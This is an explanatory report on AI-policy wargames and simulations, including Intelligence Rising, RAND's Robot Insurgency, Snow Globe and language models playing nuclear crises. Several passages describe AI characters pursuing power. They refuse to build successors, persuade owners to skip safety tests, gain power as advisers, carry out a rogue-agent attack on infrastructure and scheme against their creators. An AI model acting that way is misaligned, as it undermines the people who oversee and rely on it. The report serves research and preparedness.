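The final dice roll determines whether a team's radically transformative AI is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system prevents a good ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% with two and 51% with three. The rules themselves therefore make a bad ending more likely when several teams deploy.

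CSER lists five versions of the game: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, and two free-form games, one for large groups and one for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A standard session has 4 to 12 players, takes about four hours and covers 10 to 14 fictional years in five to seven rounds. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the charity has also helped present Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science.

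### Forty-three games, mostly from memory

The main evidence comes from *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. It leaves out games with a "policy tree", a set of AI governance policies that the designers added in 2023.

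The data are the structured recollections of three facilitators, rather than coded transcripts. The facilitators had each run 15 to 20 of the games, sometimes together. They were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. For about a quarter of the games, they had also written a report for the client. A fourth author, who hadn't facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms to refresh their memory. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and strategies, and the three sorted these answers into clusters on a virtual whiteboard.

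This is a reasonable way to collect experience, but it can't produce reliable frequencies. Most of the results are statements that something happened "often" or in "quite a few games", and people remember a nuclear war better than a dull negotiation. Turning these phrases into probabilities would be a mistake.

The players also differed from typical officials and executives. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk.

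### Races, blocs and bad losers

When research was public, the companies almost always started to race. They recruited one another's researchers and chose projects that would speed up further research. They also spent a lot of time telling governments, including the rival one, how important AI safety was. But near the end, they put most of their capacity into reaching the top level, then rushed to finish the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it.

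No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This finding depends less on memory than most of the others, since a facilitator who kept making the same offer would probably remember a team accepting it. Ignorance is also unlikely to explain it, given who the players were. But the choice came near the end of the game. Unlike a real company, which would still exist the following year, a team that waited had little time left to benefit, and it had to give up the ending it had been working towards for hours.

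Some groups did pause development before anyone had reached the top level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often led to better outcomes. Pausing was probably easier at that stage because nobody yet had the technology they were giving up.

The teams usually formed **national blocs**. Players for the Chinese government and a Chinese company spent most turns planning at the same table, though nobody had told them to. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and deceived it far more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs.

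Governments often tried to take over AI companies towards the end of a game. China usually succeeded, while the United States more often settled for a partnership in which the companies kept the final decision about deployment. Part of this difference came from the facilitators, who made American nationalisation pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. No rule required the players representing China to share a table, so their doing so is better evidence of what players believed. But those players were mostly from Europe and the United States, so it is still weak evidence about China.

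**Several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn.** This could happen when one team's breakthrough became public and others rushed to use it. But the facilitator sometimes introduced the breakthrough as an independent discovery, and in those games the facilitator partly caused the tie. Players also resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators thought this might be a failure of imagination, and pointed to the East India Company. If players reject an outcome as absurd, it will rarely occur in their games, however likely it is in reality.

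In quite a few games, **the losing side used force** to stop the leader. The losing side was typically a government and its allied company, and it often began with a cyberattack. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc was surprisingly often ahead in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a theft on the last turn could suddenly erase the research lead. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan for its chips and seized the factories there, which set American companies back significantly but didn't stop AI progress.

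Like Agent-4 and Deep-2, a losing side may prefer a probable defeat to certain irrelevance, so a treaty has to offer it something better. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of winning 100 and otherwise wins nothing, while a treaty promises the loser a future worth 60. If the loser thinks the winner will keep the treaty with probability *b*, it should hold back only if

60*b* > 20

or *b* > 1/3. The facilitators came to see agreements that protect both sides' autonomy as often necessary for the best outcomes. They also recognised that a winner could simply break its promise, and thought that preventing this would take unprecedented cooperation on each country's most sensitive technology.

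**Cooperation was difficult** even without that problem. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI together, and defections were common. To test an agreement, the facilitator could tell each party how easy it would be to cheat under the agreed inspections, then ask it in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. This can happen even if most players are honest. If four parties each independently have an 85% chance of complying, all four comply only 52% of the time.

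The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections. Governments also had to keep paying attention, but in some games they acted strongly on AI safety at the start and then moved on to other goals.

### What the designers put into the results

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and regularly shared lessons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent facilitators would be. They also ruled differently on some questions, such as how to determine whether an advanced AI was safe. The players tended to be young, educated, affluent people in Europe and North America.

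The game also concentrates on big companies, although small startups were producing many of the best AI systems. It has so few teams because, in the early free-form games, teams that neither had advanced AI research nor governed it had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. Something similar happened to NATO at The Curve and the European Union in The Endgame. Leaving such teams out makes the game easier to run, but it also means players can't discover situations in which Europe or a startup matters.

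Some findings follow directly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. It is therefore not very surprising that governments were usually slow and reactive. Players could have done better but mostly didn't, so the result shows something about how people play governments, though it can't show how fast real AI companies move.

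The findings about particular countries are weaker still. Players representing China acted more consistently on AI safety than those representing the United States, and an election that replaced a Democrat with a Republican usually disrupted existing agreements. But even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. A player with a background in AI safety may also bring the same concerns to any role, including China's.

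The game's designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to shake players' expectations and partly to keep the politics familiar. By 2024, they thought the faster timetable had been surprisingly accurate. That doesn't make the game's invasions and broken treaties any more likely.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

Players in RAND's two-hour exercises usually represent one government. In the four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025, they played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the US President. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the players discussed options from their fictional staffs. Players didn't have to prepare.

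The four runs had 14, 13, 12 and 11 participants, or 50 in total. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had been principals, and the other 33 were analysts. Everyone in the fourth run came from government, compared with one of the 12 people in the third.

The first turn begins after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, one week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. These agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

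In the first turn, all four groups argued about who had attacked. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States couldn't easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

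Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Some invented payoffs, which leave out terrorists for simplicity, show when it is sensible to take only these measures for now.

| Invented payoffs | China attacked | A rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 8 | 0 |
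| Work closely with China | 0 | 8 |
| Take only no-regret measures | 5 | 5 |

Mobilising is best if the probability that China attacked is above 62.5%, and working with China is best if it is below 37.5%. In between, the group should take the no-regret measures and keep investigating. At 50%, those measures are worth 5, while knowing the attacker would be worth 8. This is why players in every run wanted the government to invest in tracing AI attacks quickly. But if the week's delay lets an AI spread so far that the no-regret measures are worth less than 4, the group does better by acting on its best guess, whatever the probability.

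Every group also tried to shut down infected machines and cut off critical infrastructure. They doubted that the government could do this selectively, because it doesn't know exactly which systems are in use and needs the help of many companies, some foreign. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI and cooperate internationally, including with China. Their ideas for an attack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. One group noticed that its plans depended on communications networks that the AI had probably compromised. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and couldn't agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

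RAND reports these findings as lists of key issues, desired capabilities and desired plans, without giving a final recommendation for each group. Dedicated notetakers recorded every session, which is more reliable than memory. But they were specifically looking for capabilities and plans that players lacked, and a group facing a disaster will nearly always want more of both. The lists are useful for planning research but less so for deciding what to buy first, because players didn't have to choose between, say, a better way of tracing attacks and backup systems for hospitals.

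### Other crises in the same format

Robot Insurgency is one scenario in a large series. Girven, a member of RAND's team, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 people per two-hour session. He described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which it ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to accelerate American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Each group's recommendation followed from its existing beliefs, and the exercise ended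 before either could be proved wrong. In Intelligence Rising, both groups would have had to deal with the results of their choices for a few turns.

In Viral Uplift, which RAND ran ten times with 119 participants, AI is a tool that people can misuse. Someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be valuable even if no AI were involved.

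*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn adds a rival model with equivalent abilities, few safeguards and publicly available weights. The officials had to consider acting against a company their own state had funded, while relying on that company's assessment of the danger because they had no independent way to test the model. The need for government expertise in AI came up here and in Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, so it doesn't seem to depend on one scenario or country. However, all of these scenarios gave officials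 an AI problem they couldn't assess themselves, which made them likely to reach that conclusion.

### What an AI player adds and what it costs

The two designs suit different questions.

| | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| **Players** | Rival governments and companies | One government |
| **Playing time** | About four hours | Two hours |
| **Fictional time** | 10–14 years | About a week |
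| **Role of AI** | A technology to develop | An attacker that nobody plays |
| **Later events** | Depend largely on players' moves | Written beforehand |
| **Record** | Facilitators' memories, with forms for 17 of 43 games | Notes from all four runs |

Intelligence Rising can show how a race develops because real people play the rivals and can surprise one another. Robot Insurgency has no Chinese team, so when a group decides to cooperate with China, no player can refuse on China's behalf. That game is better suited to finding out what officials would want to know in the first hours of a crisis.

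Games without an AI player can't show how an AI would pursue power. In Intelligence Rising, a company's AI can't refuse to build its successor, offer a rival government a deal or persuade its owner to ignore a safety test. Players in AI Futures games have had their AIs do or try things like these. Only humans can act in Intelligence Rising, so its conflicts are between humans, and the only question about the AI's goals is whether it is safe. The game may therefore make war between states look like a larger part of the danger than it would if an AI player could exploit their quarrels.

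In Robot Insurgency, players wanted a psychological analysis of the silent AI's motives, but the scenario didn't give it any motives, so no theory about them could be right or wrong. A group that offered the AI a truce would learn nothing from its silence. Tracing the attack is also easier than it might be in reality, because players get the correct answer after a week whatever they do. An AI player could have planted evidence against China during that week and perhaps started the war that the officials feared.

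In return, organisers get much more control. They don't need to find someone who can play a superhuman mind, and a brilliant or careless AI player can't decide the result. They can also give the same crisis to many groups and change one thing at a time. For example, RAND plans to let some future groups trace the attack quickly and to give others prepared plans to criticise. If groups that can trace the attack still argue for an hour about China, better tracing probably isn't enough. If every session had a different AI player, it would be hard to say what had changed between sessions.

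RAND's team made small changes to the scenario and the options across its first four runs as it learned what produced a sharper discussion. This is sensible when developing an exercise, but differences between the groups may come partly from these changes.

An organiser could also combine the two approaches. Every group would face the same first turn of Robot Insurgency, including the evidence and the 26 deaths. An AI player with a secret goal would then choose what the agents do in the second turn and answer any offer the officials make. The first turns would still be comparable across groups, and the officials' questions about the AI's motives would have answers.

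## How are games built in which language models take the seats?

Language models can play the same crisis a hundred times and start afresh in every game, whereas a dozen people can't play that often and would know its secrets after the first session. An organiser can therefore change one thing and see how often the ending changes. But somebody first has to turn the game into a program, which means settling many details that a human facilitator would handle without noticing.

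### One round as a program

The players in a small game might be a President, an AI company and an AI with secret goals. The program starts with a world state, which records the date, each side's compute, the treaties in force and anything else that later rounds depend on. Each player gets a role prompt describing the character, its aims and its powers. One model can play all three characters if it gets a different prompt for each.

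A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to send it everything the character should remember. The program stores this text as a private memory for each player, which also lets players keep secrets from each other. For example, if the company hides a new model from the government, the program adds that fact to the company's memory and the world state, but not to the President's memory.

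After exchanging messages, the players choose their actions. An adjudicating model reads all the actions and decides what happens.

```
world = opening situation
for each player:
    memory[player] = secret goal and private facts

for each round:
    add scheduled events to world
    deliver messages and add them to the right memories
    for each player:
        action[player] = player_model(role[player],
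                                      public part of world,
                                      memory[player])
    result = judge_model(world, all actions)
    world = update(world, result)
    for each player:
        add what this player can see to memory[player]
    save prompts, messages, actions and result in the log
```

An organiser can learn much more from the log than from a debrief. They can look up exactly what the model playing the President knew when it signed a treaty, then restart the game from that round with one message removed. Rerunning the round is often a better way to find out why the model signed than reading its written reasons, which may not be the real cause of its choice.

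### Snow Globe

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, an open-source system for games in which players can try anything. Most earlier wargames for language models had a fixed menu of moves. Snow Globe comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies.

Snow Globe calls its facilitator the "control", which can write the opening situation, adjudicate each round and answer questions about the game afterwards. A player can have a persona, a short description of the character's outlook. Players can also form a team, in which every member proposes a response and a leader combines the proposals into one.

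A "history", an ordered list of text entries, serves as both world state and memory. Everyone reads the same history unless the designer gives some players an incomplete one. Storing everything as text makes new games very easy to set up, but the program doesn't keep track of quantities. If a country has ten nuclear weapons and uses two, it may have ten again later if the language model misses the change in the text.

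The control is instructed to adjudicate by weaving the players' plans into a cohesive narrative of, say, the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction was enough to produce events that no player had ordered. The worst rulings repeated earlier text or invented plans for the players. Inventing plans is the more serious fault because a player could lose a war over an order they never gave.

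Snow Globe can also run an exercise without adjudication. In HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, players respond to a random incident and then to a series of random injects. One model stood in for the whole group. In the published example, a company's chess robot has broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The model proposed an apology, an investigation and a possible recall, and promised to keep the family, the chess community and the public informed. In the next inject, employees were furious that they had learned of the accident online or from outsiders. The model had left employees out of its plan to keep people informed, but the inject matched this omission only by chance, since injects don't depend on the answers.

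A full HAIWIRE game takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more, while the simulation took less than one minute. But the simulation left out the arguments between colleagues, which may be much of the reason for holding the exercise.

Hogan and Brennen's other example has two players who don't see each other's plans. A province of the fictional country Azuristan declares independence and asks neighbouring Crimsonia for help. Each country's leader is either a "dove", who must avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", who puts the national goal first even if that requires starting a war. Each run lasted one move, which covered a year.

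| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

This shows that Snow Globe's players respond to their personas, which is useful because an earlier wargame study found that language models handled players' backgrounds poorly. But the personas mention war explicitly, so the result is weak evidence about why real leaders fight. The table also lacks a hawkish Azuristan facing a dovish Crimsonia, so it is unclear whether the jump from 4 to 14 came from two hawks provoking each other or just from Azuristan's refusal to lose a province.

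People can take any seat in Snow Globe. A web page shows them the prompt the model would have received, and the program sends back what they write. A person can face an AI opponent, lead a team of AI advisers or replace the control.

### AI assistants at the CIA's game

The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation used this mix of people and models to study how intelligence officers might work with AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people used AI assistants to plan a response to a geopolitical crisis.

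A preliminary test with Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on an organisation's own computers, had gone less well. Players tried to look up current events, but the model's knowledge ended in 2022, and some became frustrated. The organisers had also built personalised assistants based on what players said they wanted, but these behaved much alike.

For the April game, the organisers switched to the larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide and offered six ready-made personas: the Pacifist, the Aggressor, the Tactician, the Strategist, an assistant that focused on details and one that focused on the big picture. The personas gave different advice. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it supplied a detailed list.

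The choice of model also affects how a persona behaves. In testing, Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else, and GPT-3.5 did so less. An organiser who used only Mistral 7B could therefore get a peaceful ending and wrongly attribute it to the personas.

Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this was their impression, not a check of its answers.

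The chat logs from April show that only one of the six players, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. In AI Futures sessions, AI advisers have gained power because busy leaders relied on them. An organiser could test a small version of this by giving one Snow Globe assistant a secret goal and seeing whether its player noticed, though the April logs suggest that most players might never ask the assistant to explain itself.

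### AI companies played by their own models

Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model play their own developers in the open-source simulation that its designers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Unlike players in Snow Globe, the models choose from a fixed list of seven actions. A company can buy compute, invest capital, build influence, weaken a competitor, publish a narrative, lobby its government or speed up the construction of power and data centres.

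The simulation has two levels, with the United States and China above the companies. Each state and company has compute, capital and influence, along with four value settings from 0 to 100 for how far ahead it looks, how transparent it is, how much risk it accepts and how democratic it is. These settings can move by at most five points a year, so a reckless company can only become cautious gradually. The designers got the initial values by prompting a language model, then adjusted some by hand.

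The states don't choose actions. Their resources grow automatically, and a jury of models updates their values each year. Companies can lobby Washington, but nationalisation happens only if the organiser schedules it as a shock, so this simulation can't show when a government would intervene.

In each one-year turn, the companies can send one another short messages, and each chooses up to two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. A jury checks the proposed actions against the rules, and a company loses its turn if its proposals still break them after two revisions. If the companies request more compute than is available, the program divides the available compute in proportion to their requests. Other juries then score the world's prosperity and each company's alignment.

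The designers ran dozens of three-year games. In their preliminary results, a breakthrough in alignment research encouraged companies to be more transparent, while nationalisation encouraged them to hoard resources. DeepSeek kept becoming more transparent and democratic, which seemed to go against its value settings. Claude improved its score the most relative to its starting point, and no company ever scored twice as high as the runner-up. Every jury consists of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so DeepSeek's model is the only player that isn't also a judge. Claude's result would be more convincing if none of the judges were also players.

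More communication between the companies went with more cooperation, and games in which they used the message channel had higher prosperity scores. However, **the companies always told the truth about their actions**. In the formula for keeping a deal, this is like setting *q*, the chance of detecting a violation, to 1. Real companies and governments put so much effort into verification because they can't be sure of detecting violations.

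Messages may not have caused the cooperation. The companies could always send them, so models that were already inclined to cooperate may have written more. An effect is still plausible, because a simple way to communicate raised cooperation among language models from 0% to 96.7% in an experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou. The designers added the channel after reading about that experiment. To test the effect here, an organiser could switch the channel off in a random half of the games, then repeat the experiment with companies that are allowed to lie. The designers also want to add international agreements, which none of the seven actions can currently create.

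### People play and a model decides

A language model can also replace only the facilitator. In the Contrary Research game, this makes the rounds very fast. Each round starts with a 30-second briefing, then players have two minutes for open discussion, two for private deals and two to write their actions. Six rounds take 39 minutes, not counting the time the model needs.

The five teams play a safety-focused AI company, OpenBrain, the American government, China, and a coalition of Europe, Britain and their allies. Each team can submit up to three actions in its own words, so the model may have to resolve 15 at once. At one minute each, a human facilitator would need more time than the players had for the whole round.

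Contrary Research also has the model update four private scores for each team, and the highest combined score wins. The model therefore decides both what happens and how well each team did. It works from the written actions, so if China breaks a promise made in a private conversation, the American team probably has to mention the broken promise in an action for it to have any effect.

The game has no AI player, even though its background story includes an AI that schemes against its creators. The adjudicating model has to decide that AI's goals and whether it achieves them. The model could make the AI hostile in one round and harmless in the next. An organiser could prevent this by drawing the AI's goals before the game and putting them in the adjudicating model's prompt.

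Sentinel, a group that works on responses to global catastrophes, estimates odds and tells the story in separate steps. Its tool grim runs in a Telegram chat. According to *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, players can enter an ACTION, which advances the clock and may fail. They can also use INFO to ask for something they would already know in that world, or FEED to add a fact the game should treat as true.

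For each action, a "Forecaster" model lists possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the program draws one at random. A "Game Master" model then turns that outcome into a narrative. Suppose a player tries to warn the public about a new virus, and the Forecaster gives a 20% chance that newspapers take it seriously, 50% that they mention it briefly and 30% that they ignore it. A player who thinks 20% is absurd can point to that number, whereas in Snow Globe they would have to pick the same judgement out of a paragraph of narrative.

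FEED gives players some of the facilitator's power. If a player feeds in the fact that a vaccine already exists, a disaster may become a distribution problem. This helps with exploration, but an organiser who compares games should log every such fact.

People who tested grim played as themselves and often began by making sure they and their families were safe. Its developers hope AI will allow 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames. They also list weaknesses of games run by people, such as the lack of experts to play the Chinese government. Grim doesn't solve that problem yet, because expert agents are only a suggested improvement.

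In 2025 the AI Futures Project looked for a developer to build an online version of its exercise in which language models could play the other characters, so that nobody would have to facilitate. It hoped that millions of people would eventually play. One reader urged the project to allow any mix of people and models from the start, because this would be hard to add later.

The online game doesn't seem to have come out. On its donation page, the AI Futures Project describes tabletop exercises for decision-makers as work in progress, and its staff list includes such exercises in the managing director's job, but neither page mentions an online version. The project may still be working on it privately.

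### Settings that can decide the result

A group that reads only the final story of a simulated game can easily mistake the effect of a setting, most obviously the prompt, for a discovery. In the game about a race between AI companies, the designers could change the players' strategies by changing how the final score was calculated. The companies bought compute and invested when resources counted for more, and they communicated more honestly and held back in the race when the alignment score counted for more. These results don't show what the companies would do without a score.

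Even changes that seem neutral can affect how models play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race in which companies can develop AI slowly and safely, or go faster and risk losing their final reward. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or changing the format of their answers, could change their later actions even though the rules stayed the same. So before the researchers interpret any behaviour as strategy, they test whether a model remembers the rules, keeps track of the game, calculates payoffs correctly, and acts the same way when they describe the same task differently.

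The adjudicating model needs similar checks. Early judges in the Effective Altruism Forum simulation, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits. Such errors could let a company overtake its rivals by buying chips it can't afford. Newer models solved the problem, but ordinary code is safer for arithmetic. An organiser can then use the adjudicating model only for questions that can't be settled by code, such as how voters react to a nationalisation.

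Memory length is easier to overlook. If the adjudicating model sees only the previous two rounds, a treaty from the first round will be missing from its prompt in the fourth, and a company can break it without consequences. Summaries help, but they lose details too. If the program summarises the previous summary each round, and a given detail has a 90% chance of being kept each time, it survives five rounds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The program should therefore store treaties and secret projects in the world state, so that they aren't lost in summarising.

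The order of moves can decide who gets scarce resources. Suppose two companies each request 60 of the 80 available units of compute. If the program handles requests one at a time, the first company gets 60 and the second gets 20. That lead comes only from the order in which the programmer listed the companies, and it can grow in every later round. If the program instead divides the compute in proportion to the requests, each company gets 40.

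The order in which players answer can also affect what they know. Snow Globe asks its AI players for their plans one at a time to reduce the load on the hardware, but it doesn't show them one another's answers before they choose. If it did, later players would have an advantage because they could respond to earlier plans. The adjudicating model might also favour the plan it reads first, so shuffling the plans each round makes sense.

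Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same actions could lead to a treaty in one game and a war in another. Players who see only one ending can't tell how much of it was luck. This could be true even of the game from Contrary Research, which promises no dice and no luck. Snow Globe randomises its output deliberately, so that repeated games show a range of possible endings.

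Measuring that range takes many games. With 4 conflicts in 20 runs, the simulation's true rate of conflict could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. With 1 in 20, it could be from 1% to 24%, so the difference between those two rows of the Azuristan table may be due to chance. An organiser needs about 100 runs to estimate a rate to within ten percentage points. A thousand runs would give a more precise estimate, but they would not correct for any bias the adjudicating model has toward peaceful outcomes.

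## Do language models play as people or real AI systems would act?

Suppose a language model plays the American President in a scenario game and orders a cyberattack on China's data centres. The organiser might conclude that a human President would do the same, that this model is aggressive, or that the model would recommend a cyberattack if the White House used it as an adviser. These are separate claims, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

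| Claim | What to compare the model's play with |
|---|---|
| The model plays as a person would | People in the same role and the same game |
| Its play shows its own tendencies | The same model under other rules, goals and prompts |
| Its play predicts what deployed AIs would do | AI agents doing real work |

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Much of the recent debate concerns an experiment at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

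Every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its rival's move. It then writes a public signal of what it intends to do and chooses its real action, which can differ from the signal. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that runs from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The program gives each option a number, but the models see only a description. Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, is 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450, a threat of strategic strikes is 850 and full nuclear war is 1,000.

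The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and reached strategic threats in 76%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 7% of all choices. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models also differed a lot from one another, and a deadline changed how two of them fared.

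| Model | Wins against rivals, no deadline | Wins against rivals, deadline | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | Twice, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Once, by choice |

The program creates accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one, to represent a misunderstanding or a technical failure. Payne's main text says that GPT-5.2 chose options less extreme than full nuclear war both times and that accidents escalated its choices, though a few of his footnotes still say it chose full nuclear war.

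GPT-5.2's median peak on the ladder rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. All six of its wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of this would be 28/924, or about 3%. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and didn't play the same scenario with and without one, so something else in those scenarios may explain the difference. He acknowledges this, but thinks the models' consistency across scenarios suggests that the deadlines were responsible.

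Rare events are harder to judge. Claude played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, and never chose full nuclear war. A model with a 20% chance of choosing it each time would still have about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of never choosing it.

### What the game rewarded

The rules probably explain part of this aggression. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a lead of 5 wins outright. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but territory usually decides the winner. The models evidently understood this, as Claude described itself as close to total victory when it had a lead of 3.98. A good player would rarely make concessions under these rules, so the lack of concessions doesn't show that models can't back down.

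The roles also encouraged certain behaviour. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its unpredictability as a tool. But the briefing for one of the two leaders, Premier Beta, already called him unpredictable and said he made decisions with "bravado". Gemini used the same word while playing Beta, and Claude, in the same role, also wrote about its reputation for unpredictability. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a fair defence of his claim that the models differ, but the quotations still aren't good evidence of Gemini's character.

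League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, AI players could write their own moves and set their own aims. The two sides held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when Red got new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

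League and Dawson suggest that the objective, rather than the model, may cause escalation. They don't claim to have settled this, because they ran each version only a few times and their game, unlike Payne's, had no menu of moves. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying whether players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. With 400 games, 100 for each combination, an organiser could compare 200 games with a set goal to 200 without one and measure the goal's effect on nuclear use to within about ten percentage points.

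Training data may also affect how models play. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), an essay in the magazine War on the Rocks, points out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after it has started. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record would therefore get a distorted picture of how leaders think.

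In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Payne thinks this training made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame the restraint. Panda and Reddie also say that he blames escalation on the training, but his hypothesis is closer to the opposite.

### A model plays Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested whether a model could play a convincing Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a single five-turn game, which starts when a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 countries played NATO. An off-the-shelf model that Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. Its prompt gave each Russian institution a weight, with the largest for Putin's regime.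 The prompt also set a penalty for escalation that combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model playing Russia sent armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This divided the attachés playing against it. Some wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's mixture of pressure and deniability realistic.

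However, the experts thought the model's Russia was too sensible. It never made a direct nuclear threat or overreacted to an insult, and corruption and poor communication never spoiled its plans. The prompt allowed for some changes of mood, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but these were too small to make a visible difference. The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it justified a safety zone with a 1974 treaty that, as Latvia's attaché noticed, doesn't provide for such zones.

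Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game when the rules rewarded escalation, while the model in the Arctic scenario never threatened to use them when its prompt penalised escalation. The models and scenarios also differed, so the rules may not be the only cause. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that language models have one general tendency to escalate.

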